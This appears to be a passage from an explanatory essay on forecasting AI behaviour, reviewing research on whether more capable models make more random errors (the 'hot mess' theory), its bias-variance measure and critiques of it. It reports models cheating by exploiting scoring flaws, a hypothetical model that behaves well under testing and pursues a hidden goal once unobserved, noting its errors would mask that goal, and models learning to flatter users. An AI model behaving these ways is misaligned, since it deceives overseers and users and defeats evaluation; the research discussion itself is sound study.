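When a company releases a new model, a forecaster may have no record of its behavior and must start from the records of other models. How well this works depends on how similar the models are. Kelly and colleagues tested eighteen models and counted a question as correct only if a model got all four versions right on every try. Scores ranged from 19% to 92%, with an average of about 65%. A forecaster who predicted 65% for every model would have been wrong by about 17 percentage points on average. Knowing the developer wouldn't reliably improve the forecast, since OpenAI's models alone ranged from 26% to 92%. Knowing a model's size would help more, since small, fast models got the two lowest scores.

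For other questions, AI systems are a good reference class. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each of their tests was specific to a model rather than shared by all of them. In a test of which academic subjects are hard for a model, only about 4% was specific to the model, so other models' results were nearly all a forecaster needed. On tests of whether AI agents follow company policy, the figure was as high as 97%, and other models' records were almost no help. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates depend on which models they compared, but the two extremes were stable.

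Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. They measured which situations led a model to cheat more than usual, not how often it cheated overall, and found that only about 10% of the variation was specific to the model. Models could still differ widely in how often they cheat. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones, while another cheats on 40% and 80%. Both cheat twice as often on hard tasks, but the second cheats forty times as often as the first. If the test's result holds more widely, a forecaster could use older models' records to guess where a new model is most likely to cheat, but would have to test the new model to find out how often.

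## Do minds become harder to predict as they become more intelligent?

A forecaster's records usually come from AI models less capable than the newest one. If minds became less predictable as they grew more capable, those records would become less useful with each release. In games, an observer watching a stronger player is less sure of the next move but surer of the result. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested another way intelligence might make minds harder to predict. He suspected that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behavior fits any single goal, an idea he called the "hot mess" theory.

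If Sohl-Dickstein is right, the intentional stance should work less well on smarter minds, because an observer who has identified one of their goals still won't know when they will act on it. He was also testing an argument about AI risk. People who fear that a superintelligent machine would take over the world often imagine it relentlessly pursuing one goal, which seems less likely if smarter minds are less consistent.

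### Are smarter animals, people and organizations less consistent?

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 scientists who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five scientists, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein described a coherent entity as one that acts as if it has a single, consistent set of goals and doesn't undermine itself. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

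One group judged the intelligence of living things, AI models and organizations, and another group judged their coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. Kraus (2023), in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, describes this correlation as strong for living things and AI models and moderate for organizations.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the word differently. An oak tree does little except grow, so it seems to have one simple goal, while a company with many products doesn't, even if its departments work together smoothly. A rater who took coherence to mean mainly having a single goal would rank the tree far above the company, but one who took it to mean an absence of self-sabotage might not.

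Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that raters may also call behavior incoherent when they don't understand it. A crow might pursue its goals as consistently as a sea anemone does, but people can explain fewer of its actions. The anemone also has so few options that its behavior can hardly be inconsistent. If this is why the crow ranked lower, the survey shows that people find smarter minds harder to explain, but not that those minds have less consistent goals.

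Choosing well-known organizations can create the same pattern by itself. Suppose half of all organizations are clever and half are well coordinated, the two traits are unrelated, and an organization becomes famous if it has at least one of them. Then every famous organization that isn't clever is well coordinated, but only half of the clever ones are. Someone who studied only famous organizations would wrongly conclude that cleverness makes coordination worse. Selection could also create this pattern among famous people and AI models, though probably less so among animals and plants, which don't become well known mainly for being clever or coherent.

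Kraus also doubts that incoherence would make a powerful mind safe. The raters put the US Congress among the least coherent organizations, but he thinks it would still pursue goals effectively if it could achieve almost anything it wanted. Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently, so an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it would be more effective (30) than one with a capability of 10 that applies 80% (8).

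### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, so it measures the mistake that the model keeps repeating. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

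error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are correct on average.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1, and three models of increasing size answer it many times.

| | Small model | Larger model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 0.97 |
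| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The larger model's error is less than half the small one's, but its mistakes are less predictable. Whether its answers are also less predictable depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows that the correct answer is 1 but has never seen the models would guess 1 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.10 for the small model and 0.04 for the larger one. Someone who had studied both models would guess each one's average answer, with a mean squared error of 0.01 for the small model and 0.03 for the larger one.

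The largest of the three models has the highest error-incoherence, but both forecasters would predict it best because it has the lowest error and the lowest variance. Error-incoherence therefore describes the kind of mistakes a model makes rather than how unpredictable the model is.

For tests that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass a test it failed if it tried again. If a model passes a test in 10% of its attempts, its error-incoherence on that test is 0.1. If it improves and passes 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9. So on a single test, a model becomes more "incoherent" merely by getting better. Over many tests, error-incoherence can still fall, for example if the model masters the tests it used to pass sometimes and keeps failing the rest.

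### Longer reasoning and more random mistakes

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would feel about being disconnected.

These models can write out their reasoning before they answer. On every kind of task, their mistakes were more random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every try.

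Models reason longer about harder questions, so question difficulty might explain this result. To check, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same when they split software repair attempts by number of actions.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but some other difference between them could still explain the result. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the possible answers look right, while a long one can do so for almost any of them. Mistakes would then be spread over more of the answers after long reasoning, whichever model was answering.

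Making a model reason for longer doesn't seem to have the same effect. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets on the science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps unusually long reasoning is often a sign that a model's reasoning has gone wrong, while a larger budget gives it more chances to correct mistakes.

Averaging several answers also makes errors less random. The average of n independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/n of the variance. If the larger model in the table averaged three answers, its variance would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. The method is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average an attempt that deleted a file with one that didn't.

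### Do bigger models make more random mistakes?

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge questions, measuring difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining mistakes became less random as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they became somewhat more random, though the trend was noisy. Bias (consistent error) fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance (random error) fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

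The researchers also tested two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest general knowledge questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to move step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but they reduced their bias (consistent error) faster than their variance (random error), so a larger share of their remaining error was random. The smaller networks tended to get stuck partway, which kept their variance down.

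Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and how incoherent errors are inconsistent. They conclude only that making models larger probably won't by itself make their mistakes consistent.

Other measures of consistency can give different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.64, whereas their error-incoherence would be 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

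Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks for AI agents. Their overall reliability score covered consistency and other qualities, such as coping with reworded instructions and identifying answers that are likely to be wrong. As agents became more capable over two years of releases, this score improved only a little, and far less than accuracy did.

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are also much weaker than today's best models, whose errors may have a different mix of bias and variance. But the best models that took Kelly and colleagues' exam still got some easy questions wrong every time.

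### Does random error mean that a mind has no goals?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine consistently pursuing the wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that a model's error-incoherence is very weak evidence about its goals. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is random, but the total is so small that the model could still be pursuing a goal extremely well. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, although it isn't pursuing any goal.

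RobertM similarly objects that the small networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't reach the lowest point, not because they had a different goal. Bias can therefore come from a lack of skill as well as from the wrong goal.

Random behavior can also serve a goal. One reader of RobertM's post pointed out that the best players of some games would count as highly incoherent under the measure. Matching pennies is one such game.

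Sohl-Dickstein agrees that a broken program can make perfectly consistent errors. He says the measure is meant to show what kind of mistakes a model makes, separately from how many. He would still much prefer RobertM's nearly perfect model to one whose few errors were consistent. If RobertM's model ever pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, he would expect the goal to vary between copies and over time. He also apologized for parts of the blog post announcing the research, and the team revised it to clarify that "incoherence" referred only to errors.

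He defends the results on model size by saying that two of the three main comparisons show a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are his 2023 survey of opinions and the bowl experiment. The third, the only one that measured real language models, had mixed results.

Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagree about a model that behaves well during testing but pursues a different goal once it can get away with it. RobertM thinks the research assumes away this possibility. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would have a large bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people didn't want.

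He is right about how the model would behave once it stopped pretending. During the tests, though, it would try to give the right answers, and its few mistakes might be random slips. If so, its error-incoherence would be high, and the researchers would see no sign of its real goal. To detect the bias, they would have to measure it in the situation where the model changes its behavior. Bellot and colleagues described the same difficulty for an observer who has watched an agent only under the old conditions.

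Another reader defended the research by arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so random failures are some evidence against such a goal. This seems right for a model that isn't hiding anything, but only for the kinds of task the researchers tested.

Those tasks mostly had clear correct answers, so there was little risk of rewarding a model for the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues accept that this risk is greater for other tasks. For example, if a company trains a model to get high ratings from users, the model may learn to flatter them. A more capable model would then flatter them more reliably, and bias could become the main source of its error.

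### Hard to foresee, random and consistent at once

Three claims about smarter agents can seem to contradict each other. One is that their actions are harder to predict, which depends on the observer as well as the agent. A chess program might play the same move every time it sees a position, but a beginner seeing that position for the first time still couldn't guess the move.

Another claim is that smarter agents' errors are more random, which we can test by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. Smarter agents' choices may also be more consistent with a single set of beliefs. To test that, we have to compare an agent's answers to different questions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder did this with language models and found that the more capable models were more consistent.

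All three claims can be true together. Suppose two models label each of 100 patients as having kidney disease or not, and a layperson who can't interpret laboratory results tries to predict the labels. The weaker model labels every patient with high blood pressure ill and everyone else healthy. The layperson notices this rule and predicts all 100 labels. The rule is wrong about the same 20 patients every time, so the model's error-incoherence is 0. But its choices don't fit one set of beliefs, because it refuses every bet that a patient is ill, even at excellent odds and just after labeling that patient ill.

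The stronger model uses dozens of laboratory results and is always right about 90 of the patients. It gives each of the other ten about a 50% chance of having the disease, and its answer about each is right half the time. It therefore makes about five mistakes in each round. A second try would correct about half of those, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

The stronger model's choices still fit a single belief about each patient. If doctors told it to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease, it would screen all ten uncertain patients every time. Its answers vary only when it must choose between "ill" and "healthy" at close to even odds.

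The layperson can't interpret the laboratory results and has to keep using the blood pressure rule. If 15 of the rule's 20 mistakes are about patients whom the stronger model always gets right, the layperson will predict about 80 of the model's answers. A kidney specialist who understood the results as well as the model does would predict about 95. The layperson misses 15 more than the specialist because they lack medical knowledge. Both miss about five because the model's answers vary, and more medical knowledge wouldn't prevent those errors.
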